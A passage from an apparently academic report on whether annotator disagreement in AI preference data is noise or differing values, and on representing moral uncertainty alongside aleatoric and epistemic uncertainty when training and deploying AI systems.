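*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a related result by Qin and colleagues. When annotators have different preferences, pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify how those preferences are distributed. Rankings of three or more responses are necessary, since they reveal several of one person's preferences together. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that even preference datasets with several annotators per item and each annotator's own labels are scarce.

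Real groups are probably a mixture of settled and wavering people. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated some questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the order of the patients and their features to make the repetition harder to notice. Their second study had 82 participants. In one of its cases, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited longer and would be able to work more hours. The answers split 63% to 37%.

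On average, participants gave their own more common answer to this question 86% of the time. This figure would have been about 65% if everyone had answered at random with the same 63/37 odds, and 100% if each person had always given the same answer. By a rough calculation from these averages, knowing each participant's usual answer would remove more than a third of the 0.95 bits of uncertainty about their next answer. Much of the split therefore came from lasting differences between people, but participants also wavered a good deal.

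People may waver because they are unsure rather than careless. Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often on cases they found difficult, and hardly ever on cases where nearly everyone agreed. Someone who is 60% confident that telling the daughter is wrong may say "wrong" one day and "not wrong" another. Chance may partly determine which answer they give, but the doubt behind it is their own moral uncertainty. A group of such people would look exactly like the wavering group, and calling their answers noise would hide that all of them were unsure.

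### What a majority would prove

The choice between noise and different values has large consequences for what a developer can infer. As another illustration, suppose that there is one correct answer to whether telling the daughter is wrong, that each of the 100 people is right 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Suppose also that the developer starts with even odds. Each answer of "wrong" multiplies the odds that telling her is wrong by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each answer of "not wrong" divides them by 1.5. After 60 of one and 40 of the other,

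odds that telling her is wrong = 1.5^(60 − 40) = 1.5^20 ≈ 3,300 to 1

The developer should now be 99.97% confident that the majority is right. Uncertainty about what the next person will say is still 0.97 bits, but uncertainty about the moral question has fallen to about 0.004 bits. If 1,000 people had split in the same proportions, the odds that the majority is right would exceed 10^35 to 1.

Treating disagreement about values as independent error is therefore a strong assumption. Under it, a split that looks like evidence of a hard question becomes near-proof that the larger side is right. The calculation fails if the 60 and the 40 are expressing different values instead of estimating the same thing. Each answer then gives information about the respondent, and a larger survey would measure the split more precisely but would not help the developer learn whether the daughter ought to be told.

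It can also fail when there is one correct answer, because errors may not be independent. Suppose the 100 people took their views from five teachers, each followed by 20 people, and the teachers split three to two. The 100 answers would then provide no more evidence than the teachers' five, and if each teacher is right 60% of the time, the odds in favour of the majority are only 1.5 to 1.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that people are right more often than not. If each person were right only 40% of the time, the same answers would favour the minority by 3,300 to 1. We can't tell from the answers which assumption is correct, because people who are right 60% of the time about a wrong act say "wrong" as often as people who are right 40% of the time about a permissible one. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed goals raise the same problem. This problem also explains why Sun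 and colleagues' model became confident in the reversed preferences once those preferences were in the majority. As with the trusted adviser, nobody has a set of known answers to check people against.

Asking people twice does not remove this difficulty, because it distinguishes passing slips from lasting views, and a lasting view can still be a mistake. If each of the 100 members of the settled group had reached a firm opinion independently, through reasoning that leads to the truth 60% of the time, the odds would again be 3,300 to 1, even though nobody changes their answer. Asking them again would add no evidence, whereas each new round of answers from the wavering group could.

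Whether disagreement about values is noise depends on whether people's views are independent evidence about a single correct answer. If, as cognitivists think, there is a fact about whether the daughter should be told, at least one side must be mistaken. On the preference account, both sides may be reporting their preferences accurately. Data on how often people disagree cannot show which account is right, so a developer who describes the split as error is assuming that there is a correct answer.

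### Separating differences of view from errors

Researchers have nevertheless made progress on distinguishing some sources of disagreement. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), an early step, uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is answering, what they were asked to judge, or a momentary lapse of reason.

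They prove that a model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Borda count doesn't account for how much each person cares. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from wealthier families and prefer not to read about grants for poor students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need the money.

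The same could happen with the clinic's assistant. Suppose 60 people think that telling the daughter is 1 point worse than withholding the diagnosis, and 40 think it is 5 points better. Telling her is better by 1.4 points on average, but the comparisons favour withholding by 60 to 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. They also show that the noise assumption does little harm when hidden context affects every response in the same random way and its distribution is not too unusual, because the Bradley-Terry formula then still ranks the responses by their average value.

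Their own method learns a range of possible scores for each response. The width of the range represents hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it can remain even with infinite data. They tested the method on comparisons made under two sets of instructions, one asking which response was more helpful and the other which was less harmful. For one version of the method, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores with only the helpfulness data and 77% with only the harmlessness data, but 53% with both together. The method had detected a conflict between the two standards from data that did not show which standard had produced each label.

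Siththaranjan and colleagues used this detection to make a reward model less likely to prefer harmful responses. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving such responses, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response to a safe one 25% of the time. A version of their method that scored each response near the bottom of its range did so 13% of the time, but was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness. However, hidden context includes both differing values and irrationality, so a wide range of scores does not show which of them caused the disagreement.

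Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined why annotators disagree. They obtained individual annotators' judgements for two datasets of chatbot responses and found substantial disagreement on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They then read a sample of these disagreements from each dataset. Response length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in one sample and 44% in the other. Mistakes in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreement comes from people's own preferences rather than annotator error.

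This is good evidence against treating all disagreement as error, but weaker evidence about moral disagreement. Most of the causes were unclear requests or matters of style, such as length and format, on which people can differ without disagreeing about what is right. Disagreement over safety contributed to 16% of the cases in one sample and none in the other.

Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. This is a failure even if disagreement is noise, because a model that fitted a 60/40 split would predict close to 60%. The common practice of keeping only the majority's choice makes this worse by turning 60/40 into 100/0, but the problem remained when the team trained on every annotator's label. Their alternative models, which predict a range of rewards, better distinguished divided cases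 from agreed ones. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) likewise keeps the share of annotators who chose each response and uses it as a signal of uncertainty about preferences.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a more detailed breakdown, adapted from how psychologists and survey researchers study measurement error. In their model, each person may have their own "true" label for an item, which combines an interpretation shared by the whole population with that person's difference from it. The label the person actually gives also depends on three other factors. The table applies their scheme to the clinic.

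| Source of variation | What it covers | Possible example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of interpretation | A lasting difference in what a person thinks the right label is | Someone gives confidentiality more weight than others do |
| Difficulty of the item | Ambiguity that affects everyone | The request does not say whether the father can be consulted |
| Habits of the annotator | A tendency that appears across many items | Someone labels nearly every disclosure "wrong" without reading closely |
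| Passing circumstances | Variation from one occasion to the next | Someone answers differently when tired |

Only the first source is a difference of view. To estimate all four, researchers need several people to judge the same items on more than one occasion. Chew and colleagues found suitable data in an existing study of 500 pairs of sentences, in which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other and explained their answers. Two months later, they assessed all the answers and explanations, including their own, under blinded conditions.

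When Chew and colleagues counted departures from the group's consensus as errors, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. This result is less informative than it seems, because the measure of ambiguity came from the annotations themselves. When they instead counted an answer as an error only if the annotator later rejected it, the odds of an error were about a third lower on ambiguous items. People tended to stand by their answers on the items where the group was divided, as members of a settled group would.

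Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits individual truths better than a single shared one, but their results are more mixed than this suggests. They had proposed that individual truths would show up as large differences between labellers, and between particular pairs of labeller and judge, relative to the differences between items. But the items varied more than either. The largest differences were in how strictly people judged answers, which could reflect habit rather than interpretation. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or received the same training. The study's method could be used to investigate moral disagreement, but with only four annotators and a task about language, its results don't show what such an investigation would find.

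High agreement among annotators would not show that their labels are right either. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. They distinguish reliability (whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated) from validity (whether it measures the right thing). If annotators all misunderstand an instruction in the same way, their labels are reliable but not valid. Harvey and colleagues trace problems with labels to five sources (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity) and argue that each may need a different remedy. For example, clearer instructions might settle whether "wrong" means illegal or immoral, but would not resolve a disagreement between people who value privacy differently.

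Reasoning about disagreement can also become circular, as *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) points out. Researchers take disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective, then use that supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate. The paper finds that most work assumes either that all variation is noise or that all of it is meaningful. Asking people the same question more than once and recording their reasons partly avoids the circularity, because both give evidence about a person's view that does not depend on whether others share it.

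### Where the noise label is correct

Disagreement is aleatoric if the target is the next label from an unidentified annotator. If a developer knows that 60% of people object to telling the daughter, but knows nothing about the next person, the best forecast is a 60% chance that they object, and more anonymous answers won't improve it. This is true for both the settled group and the wavering one, even if nobody is mistaken.

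On this reading, disagreement can be both aleatoric and meaningful. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) call annotators' disagreement about emotions "not noise but a structure" and measure it with the aleatoric term of the entropy decomposition. They trained a model to predict how annotators' votes on online comments would be distributed among 28 emotions. Across the 23 emotions they compared, the model's aleatoric uncertainty had a correlation of 0.49 with the annotators' disagreement, compared with 0.29 for an ordinary ensemble. The estimate of 0.49 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.78, but it suggests that the aleatoric term can partly track how divided people are.

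Disagreement may also matter little for a summary of many items. *Whose Gold?* compared crowdworkers' and screened experts' judgments of the same 10,461 pairs of responses from six chatbots. The two groups often disagreed about individual pairs but ranked the chatbots in the same order. But the paper estimates that the same amount of disagreement would change the order of ten chatbots 86% of the time.

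The classification becomes misleading when developers use it to decide what to ask next. Gruber and colleagues note that a common active learning strategy is to request labels for the examples with the highest entropy. If people are firmly divided about confidentiality, this strategy may keep sending cases like the daughter's to new annotators, whose answers will divide in the same way. The developer could learn more by asking annotators which considerations led to their answers, or by asking the same people about related cases.

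It also misleads when a forecast of what people prefer becomes a rule for what to do. A chatbot that maximised only the reward would withhold the diagnosis every time, since that response scores 0.41 higher. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, as Sun and colleagues do. If the original model was equally likely to tell the daughter or withhold the diagnosis, the best policy under that penalty withholds it with odds of e^(0.41/β) to 1, where β is the weight of the penalty. A weight of 1 reproduces the 60/40 split. A weight of 0.1 gives odds of about 58 to 1, so the chatbot would almost never do what 40 of the 100 people thought acceptable, even though the reward model had correctly predicted their share of the answers.

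## Representing moral uncertainty as a third component

Moral uncertainty may need its own category if it is neither noise nor ordinary ignorance of fact. Designers can also keep it separate for practical reasons, without deciding what it is. Either way, the representation they choose determines what a system can calculate.

### Arguments for and against a third kind

People reduce moral uncertainty by argument and reflection more than by collecting data. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021) model moral uncertainty separately from empirical uncertainty in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*. In a summary of an earlier version of the paper, they write that observation can remove empirical uncertainty but not normative uncertainty.

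The usual measures of uncertainty also assume part of the answer to a moral question. The measure in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* requires a loss function, but someone unsure how to weigh confidentiality against a family's need doesn't know which loss function to use. The choice of target can also hide the moral question, as when a developer settles for predicting what most nurses would say.

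Moral standards may also lack a common scale. If we don't know whether the patient signed a consent form, we can still use a single standard to score how bad it would be to tell his daughter in either case. But a utilitarian might score the breach at −10, while someone who thinks that doctors may never break a confidence would prohibit it without giving it a score. There may be no further standard for comparing the two.

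The opposing view is that any unknown can enter a probability model as another variable. The bias of the workshop coin, the existence of the form and the correct moral standard would each have a probability for every possible value, and the same rules of probability would apply to all three. Dietrich and Jabarian themselves point out that normative uncertainty is formally comparable to having to choose without knowing who one will turn out to be, as in John Harsanyi's and John Rawls's thought experiments.

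One view is that a third category adds only a label, because some of the features said to distinguish moral uncertainty also appear in other kinds of ignorance. Someone unsure whether n² + n + 41 is always prime can find out by reasoning, without observation. The robot that didn't know how bad lava was had an uncertain loss function, and its engineer could have resolved that uncertainty by telling it. The lack of a common scale between moral standards is harder to find elsewhere, but it causes trouble only when someone compares how good the options are, not when they assign probabilities to the standards.

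Dietrich and Jabarian object to the simplest way of adding the variable, which is to include moral information in the states of the world in Savage's decision theory. In that theory, a person's beliefs determine the probabilities of states, and their values separately determine the utilities of consequences. Suppose the cook with the doubtful sixth egg adds a state in which the egg is rotten and waste doesn't matter. That state already fixes how bad it is to lose the other five eggs, so the cook's values no longer have a separate role. Dietrich and Jabarian argue that even the versions of the theory in which utilities depend on the state do not allow states to include moral information. Their own model still includes the variable, but it assigns probabilities to moral standards and keeps those standards separate from the facts.

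The remaining dispute is about whether the label is useful. Researchers who study language models have already gone beyond two categories for practical reasons. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) separates ambiguity in the question, gaps in the model's knowledge, and randomness in how the model picks its words. The remedies are, respectively, a clarifying question, a search for information, and a change in how the model samples its answers. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) lists four sources of uncertainty, two of which influence the others. By the same standard, moral uncertainty deserves a label too, since the clinic's assistant could not use any of these remedies to determine how much confidentiality matters.

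However, a useful category of uncertainty may still be measured poorly. Taparia and colleagues estimated knowledge gaps with an ensemble of five fine-tuned versions of each model. On trivia questions, these estimates predicted mistakes no better than guessing, scoring 0.50 for both models tested, where 1 would be perfect. Sensitivity to the question's wording predicted mistakes better, scoring 0.71 for one model and 0.76 for the other.

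### Three representations

The most direct way to represent moral uncertainty is as a separate variable. Dietrich and Jabarian start with a finite set of valuations, each of which gives every option a number. A person has a degree of confidence in each valuation, and these degrees add up to 1. Valuations may differ in principle, as a utilitarian one differs from an egalitarian one, or only in a parameter, such as how much extra weight to give the worst off. The model represents empirical uncertainty separately, by treating each option as a lottery that assigns probabilities to outcomes. Each valuation scores these lotteries.

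At the clinic, staff might be 60% confident in a valuation that favours confidentiality and 40% confident in one that favours the family. The entropy of the standard would be 0.97 bits, and a good argument or a trusted adviser could change it. Entropy depends only on these levels of confidence, but averaging an option's value across valuations requires a common scale. Dietrich and Jabarian call their assumptions about measuring and comparing value strong and debatable.

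The variable also needs a true value. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* points out that people are unsure which normative view is correct, whether any view is correct independently of what people think, and whether one view is correct for everyone. A designer could add "no standard is correct" to the list of possible values. But then there might also be no answer to whether the daughter ought to be told, so the model would have neither a target to predict nor a correct standard.

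Bradley and Drechsler propose representing uncertainty about standards without probabilities. They think a single utility function is enough if doubt about value is mild. For example, someone unsure which of two goods is better may prefer a few of each to a lot of either, and their utilities for mixed bundles will reflect that doubt. For severe doubt, they recommend a set of utility functions, each representing one way to resolve the doubt. Through moral inquiry, a person removes functions that experience or deliberation shows to be untenable, instead of changing a probability.

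To choose an option, the person needs a way to combine the functions. Bradley and Drechsler name three methods without choosing among them: the average utility, the minimum utility, and a weighted average of the maximum and the minimum. With made-up scores for the clinic, these methods can lead to different choices even if the facts are certain.

| Option | Utility if confidentiality matters more | Utility if the family's need matters more | Average | Minimum |
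|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the daughter | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Withhold the diagnosis | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Refer her to a member of staff | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Telling her has the higher average, but referring her to staff has the higher minimum. Telling her has the higher weighted average only if the maximum gets more than three-eighths of the weight.

The average also depends on how many functions are in the set. If someone adds a near copy of the function that favours confidentiality, the average for withholding rises to about 5.7 and becomes the highest, although nobody has learned anything. Weights on the functions could correct for this, but they would play much the same role as the probabilities that the set was meant to avoid. The minimum is more stable, but it depends only on the worst score. Both rules assume that a 5 in one column means the same as a 5 in the other, so a set of utility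 functions still needs a common scale even though it doesn't need probabilities.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner, a program that chooses a sequence of actions. It uses probabilities for outcomes but only a ranking for moral theories, with ties allowed. Each theory values outcomes in its own way. A utilitarian theory gives each outcome a number and takes the average. An absolute ban on stealing marks each outcome as a violation or not, and any chance of a violation counts against the plan. Kolker and colleagues leave it to the system's owners, regulators or the people it affects to choose and rank the theories.

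In their main example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simplest version, a delivery is due in two hours and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits, so his chance of surviving the wait is 16%. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, the expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting. Stealing is therefore better under the utilitarian theory, and waiting is better under the ban.

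If one theory ranks above the other, the planner follows the higher-ranked theory. If they rank equally, the planner counts the objections that someone could make in hindsight for each possible outcome of a plan. An objection is valid if, by some theory's measure, another plan could have led to a better outcome and also looked better in advance. The planner weights each outcome's count by the outcome's probability and chooses the plan with the lowest total. A bad outcome alone is therefore not an objection to a plan that looked best in advance.

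Kolker and colleagues tested a longer version of the story, in which Hal can also be caught or leave money for Carla. When Hal's and Carla's survival ranked equally, the planner selected stealing, with an objection score of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing raised the score to 0.237 but did not change the decision. The planner also selected stealing when Hal's survival ranked first, and waiting when Carla's ranked first, both with a score of zero.

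The ranking blocks objections based on a lower-ranked theory when a higher-ranked one supports the plan, so whoever ranks the theories can bring the score to zero without resolving the moral question. Ranks also cannot distinguish 60% from 90% confidence in a theory, or change gradually as someone hears arguments. The method also takes a lot of computation, and Kolker and colleagues recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

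### A three-part decomposition

Of the three representations, only the separate variable gives the moral standard a probability distribution, which an entropy decomposition needs. The entropy of that distribution can still be misleading, because there may be one bit of uncertainty about which of two standards is correct even when both recommend the same act in every case, leaving no doubt about what to do. A more useful quantity is how much learning the correct standard would reduce uncertainty about the right act. The derivation below is original to this report, but it uses only the chain rule for mutual information.

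Write Y for the target, here whether an act is right, S for the correct moral standard, and F for the facts that someone could find out. Learning both S and F would remove some of the entropy of Y and leave the rest as noise:

H(Y) = I(Y; S, F) + H(Y | S, F)

The chain rule splits the first term on the right into two:

H(Y) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; F | S) + H(Y | S, F)

Total uncertainty is the sum of the information gained by learning the moral standard, the information then gained by learning the facts, and the noise that remains. If the standard is known, the first term is zero and the other two are the usual epistemic and aleatoric terms, with the facts in place of the model's weights.

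The first two terms depend on the order in which we take the standard and the facts. Suppose a clinic has one place left and is considering an applicant who is either the neediest person on the list or the one who has waited longest, but not both. These two possibilities are equally likely. The right standard is also equally likely to be need or waiting time, independently of the facts about the applicant. The applicant should get the place if they meet the right standard, which has a probability of 50%, so the total uncertainty is one bit.

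If the clinic first learns that need is the right standard, the applicant still has an even chance of being the neediest. One bit of uncertainty remains, so none of it counts as uncertainty about the standard. Learning which description is true then removes the whole bit, which counts as uncertainty about the facts. If the clinic instead first learns that the applicant is the neediest, one bit still remains, because need and waiting time are equally likely to be the right standard. Learning the standard then removes the whole bit, which now counts as uncertainty about the standard.

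The table compares this case with three variations. All the figures are in bits.

| Case | Standard first: standard, facts | Facts first: standard, facts | Noise in either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need or waiting time, with both descriptions equally likely | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| The same, but the applicant is 90% likely to be the neediest | 0.53, 0.47 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| The applicant is known to be the neediest | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
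| Need or benefit, where benefit is unpredictable | 0, 0.5 | 0.31, 0.19 | 0.5 |

In the second row, learning the standard moves the forecast from 50% to either 90% or 10%, so it provides 0.53 bits, as learning the bias of the workshop coin did. In the third row, the only unknown fact might be which side of town the applicant lives on. That fact is irrelevant under both standards, so the standard accounts for the whole bit in either order.

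In the fourth row, the right standard is either need or benefit from treatment. The applicant has an even chance of being the neediest, which the clinic can check, and an even chance of benefiting more than the other candidates, which no test can predict. If benefit is the right standard, whether the applicant should get the place depends on chance. This leaves an average of half a bit of noise in either order.

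When the standard and the facts are independent, each is assigned at least as much of the uncertainty when taken second as when taken first. The difference is I(S; F | Y), which is how much someone who already knew the right answer would learn about the facts from being told the standard. In the first row this is one bit, because anyone who knew that the applicant should get the place and that need was the right standard could infer that the applicant was the neediest.

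Neither order is always correct. The first component's share is how much uncertainty learning it alone would remove, and the second's is how much more learning it afterwards would remove. If the clinic can look up the applicant's record in a minute, it makes sense to take the facts first, and the moral share is then the uncertainty staff would still have after the search. If the record is lost, settling the moral question in the first row would not help with this applicant, so the moral share there should be zero. A system that chose inquiries one at a time by how much each would reduce uncertainty could reject both in the first row, although doing both would remove the uncertainty.

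This gives the opposing case some support. The combined share of the standard and the facts, I(Y; S, F), is the same in either order, so the order affects only the split between moral and factual ignorance and leaves the share due to noise unchanged. Taparia and colleagues face a similar difficulty without any moral variable. An ambiguous question can also make a model's choice of words more variable, so they treat their three components as a diagnosis and do not add them up.

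But leaving the standard out of the model would be worse. In the third row, a model that included only the facts would still have one bit of uncertainty about who should get the place, even given every fact about the applicant. The formula would count that bit as noise, although none of it comes from chance. Including the standard avoids this mistake, whether or not moral uncertainty counts as a third kind of uncertainty.

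Calculating the moral share still requires a probability for each standard. In the first row, the total is one bit whatever those probabilities are, but with the facts first, the moral share is the entropy of the standard, which is one bit at even odds, 0.47 bits at nine to one, and zero if one standard is certain. Someone who accepts Bradley and Drechsler's view that severe doubt does not support precise probabilities could report only a range, possibly from zero to one bit.

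### When the variable is the meaning of a question

A method from language-model research shows that the mathematics does little to determine whether uncertainty is labelled aleatoric or epistemic. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) aims to separate the uncertainty due to an ambiguous question from the uncertainty due to a model's lack of knowledge. The standard approach compares several models, which is expensive when each is a large language model and impossible for an outsider who cannot retrain it. Hou and colleagues instead used a single model and varied the question.

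Their method has two steps. Given a question such as "Who is the president of this country?", a language model first writes several clarifications, for example that "this country" means the United States. The model being tested then answers each clarified version several times. Write X for the original question, C for the clarification and Y for the model's answer. The decomposition, with E_C for the average over clarifications, is

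H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E_C[ H(Y | X, C) ]

This has the same form as the two-part formula for an ensemble of models, with clarifications in place of weights, but the labels are reversed. Hou and colleagues call the mutual information aleatoric rather than epistemic because no amount of training would reveal which country the person meant. They assume that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, so they treat the remaining entropy as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They acknowledge that this departs from the traditional definition.

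Suppose a model gives one answer with a probability of 90% on one reading and 10% on another, and the two readings are equally likely. The mutual information is 0.53 bits and the remaining entropy is 0.47 bits. An ensemble of two models that forecast 90% and 10% would give the same two numbers, but with the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" swapped. The numbers alone do not show which share is reducible, because that depends on who could learn the variable (the reading in the first case, the model in the second) and how.

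The method was useful in early tests. Hou and colleagues used the mutual information to identify ambiguous questions in a sample of 200, with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, giving the answers. The mutual information scored 0.72, where guessing would score 0.5. The aleatoric term from a makeshift ensemble, built by giving the same model different sets of worked examples, scored 0.54. The mutual information's score rose to 0.90 when they replaced the machine-written clarifications with the dataset's own. They also proposed letting users choose the clarification that matches what they meant.

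Later researchers kept the labels but measured the uncertainty differently. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, measured how similar answers are instead of sorting them into "same meaning" and "different meaning". Their example is the question of who has won the most World Series in baseball, which could be about teams or players. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, likewise treats differences between clarifications as aleatoric and differences within a clarification as epistemic. Azizi suggests asking for clarification when the aleatoric part dominates, and looking up information or declining to answer when the epistemic part dominates. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) instead infers the source of uncertainty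 from the pattern of answers, without changing the question.

A developer could apply the same method to moral standards. The clinic's assistant would answer the daughter's request once under a reading that puts confidentiality first and once under a reading that puts the family's need first. If the answers differed, the mutual information would be high. A developer who followed Hou and colleagues would call this uncertainty aleatoric and ask the user to choose a reading, while one who thought the model had failed to learn the standard would call it epistemic and look for more training data. The mutual information would be the same in both cases, so it could not show which developer was right.

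Asking the user can resolve ambiguity because the user knows what they meant. If the daughter asks whether the assistant is "allowed" to tell her, she may be asking about the law or about what is right, and she can say which. But saying she means what is right doesn't make her family's need outweigh her father's confidentiality. She also has an interest in the answer, which is a reason for the assistant not to let her choose the standard for judging it.

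The measurement has two further limits for moral standards. It detects only changes in the model's answers, so an assistant trained to withhold every diagnosis would have a mutual information of zero even if the moral question were unresolved. It also covers only the standards on the list. Azizi similarly proves that, for factual questions, a set of answers drawn from a model's samples cannot include the correct one if the model never produced it. Hou and colleagues could improve their results with the clarifications supplied with their dataset, but no dataset contains every moral standard that might be correct.

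## Whether moral and empirical uncertainty call for the same decision rule

A system that has a probability for each moral standard still needs a rule for choosing what to do. If the right rule is the one people use when unsure of the facts, the system can include both moral and empirical uncertainty in one calculation. It would then need to separate them only to decide what to look up and what to think about. If the two kinds of uncertainty call for different rules, a system that treats them the same way will sometimes make the wrong choice.

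### Averaging over moral theories

Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in 20 years, and that a million-dollar device could deflect it if work starts now. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, considers it obvious that people should build the device, despite a 99.9% chance of wasting the money. Sepielli then asks whether the same reasoning applies to moral uncertainty. Someone who thinks that eating meat is probably fine, but that it might be seriously wrong, may have a reason to avoid it.

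The most widely discussed rule for such cases is to maximise expected choiceworthiness:

expected choiceworthiness of an option = sum over theories of (confidence in the theory × the option's value on that theory)

This is the ordinary formula for expected value, with moral theories in place of states of the world. In the LSE post that compares the two pairs of distinctions, Zanetti gives an example with three options and two theories that someone finds equally credible.

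| Option | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The rule selects B, although B is not the best option on either theory. The physician Jill's choice of drug A had the same structure.

Under a rival rule, My Favourite Theory, one acts on the theory one finds most credible. Someone 51% confident in theory 1 would then choose A, gaining 20 if theory 1 is correct and losing 80 if it is not. Gustafsson defended this rule with Torpman in 2014 but later argued against it in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), where maximising expected moral value gives a more compelling answer in the opening case.

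### Two arguments for a single rule

MacAskill and colleagues give a reason to use the same decision rule for moral and empirical uncertainty. A diner who can't decide between lobster and a vegetarian meal may not know whether the uncertainty is about lobster physiology or about whether animal suffering matters. If each kind of uncertainty had its own rule, the diner would have a reason to work out which kind it was before ordering, which MacAskill and colleagues find implausible.

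Zanetti replies that people are morally uncertain, in the relevant sense, only when they are torn between moral views. They must then know what those views are and imply, so they should be able to tell how much of their doubt is moral. That seems too optimistic about ordinary diners. Even for someone who knows all the probabilities, the moral share can depend on whether one considers the standard or the facts first, as the example of the clinic's last place showed. But a decision rule that treats the two kinds of doubt differently needs only separate probabilities for the facts and for the theories, not the shares. The diner also has another reason to separate the two kinds of doubt, because a biologist could help with the question about physiology but not the one about what matters.

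MacAskill and colleagues also argue that it would be arbitrary to use a different rule for moral uncertainty, since people maximise expected value when they are unsure about dice, the weather or other people's behaviour.

Zanetti replies that risk analysts often treat aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differently, so using a single rule for all uncertainty is not the universal practice that the argument suggests. However, those analysts distinguish uncertainties by their source, not their subject, so their practice doesn't show that moral uncertainty in particular should be an exception. Zanetti also replies that moral uncertainty may resemble uncertainty about scientific models, for which many people already use different rules.

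Researchers disagree about how to respond to model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a model is of the right type. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has gradually moved from precise probabilities to five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Some decision theorists advise against using the models' average estimate to maximise expected value. They would use only estimates that deserve enough confidence for the stakes of the decision. Zanetti proposes treating at least some moral uncertainty in this way, particularly uncertainty about how to compare values across theories.

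### Whether moral theories share a unit

When two models in an ensemble forecast 0.9 and 0.1 for the same outcome, their average is also a probability of that outcome. An average of the values that different moral theories assign may be meaningless, because the theories may lack a common scale. The asteroid case avoids this difficulty because, on every moral view that most people find plausible, losing a million dollars is far less bad than losing humanity. MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, limit their rule to situations where people can compare amounts of value across theories because, they write, expected choiceworthiness would otherwise be undefined.

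Some theories only rank options. Zanetti describes treating such theories as voters, for instance with the Simpson–Kramer method, which selects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. But voting discards the information that made B attractive. Theory 1 ranks the options A, B, C and theory 2 ranks them C, B, A, so with equal confidence in each theory, every pair of options ties.

If the theories do give amounts, one can normalise them by rescaling each theory's numbers so that they can be added. Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same highest and lowest value in each situation. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to give every theory the same variance. Made-up scores for the clinic show that the two methods can disagree. Suppose staff are 48% confident in a standard that favours confidentiality and 52% confident in one that favours the family.

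| Option | Value if confidentiality matters more | Value if the family matters more | Expected value, equal ranges | Expected value, equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the diagnosis | 10 | 0 | 4.8 | 1.18 |
| Refer her to a member of staff | 5 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.59 |
| Tell the daughter | 0 | 10 | 5.2 | 1.10 |

Both standards already run from 0 to 10, so Lockhart's method does not change the scores, and telling her ranks higher than withholding. To equalise the variances, one divides each standard's scores by their standard deviation, which is 4.08 for the confidentiality standard and 4.71 for the family standard. This gives the confidentiality standard slightly more influence, and withholding then ranks higher.

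Adding an option that nobody would choose can also reverse the decision that Lockhart's method gives. Suppose that staff are instead 60% confident in the confidentiality standard, so withholding scores 6 and telling scores 4. Now suppose the clinic could also post the diagnosis on its website, which is worth −10 on the confidentiality standard and 0 on the family standard. Rescaling the confidentiality standard to run from 0 to 10 again raises the value of telling from 0 to 5. Telling then scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, and withholding still scores 6.

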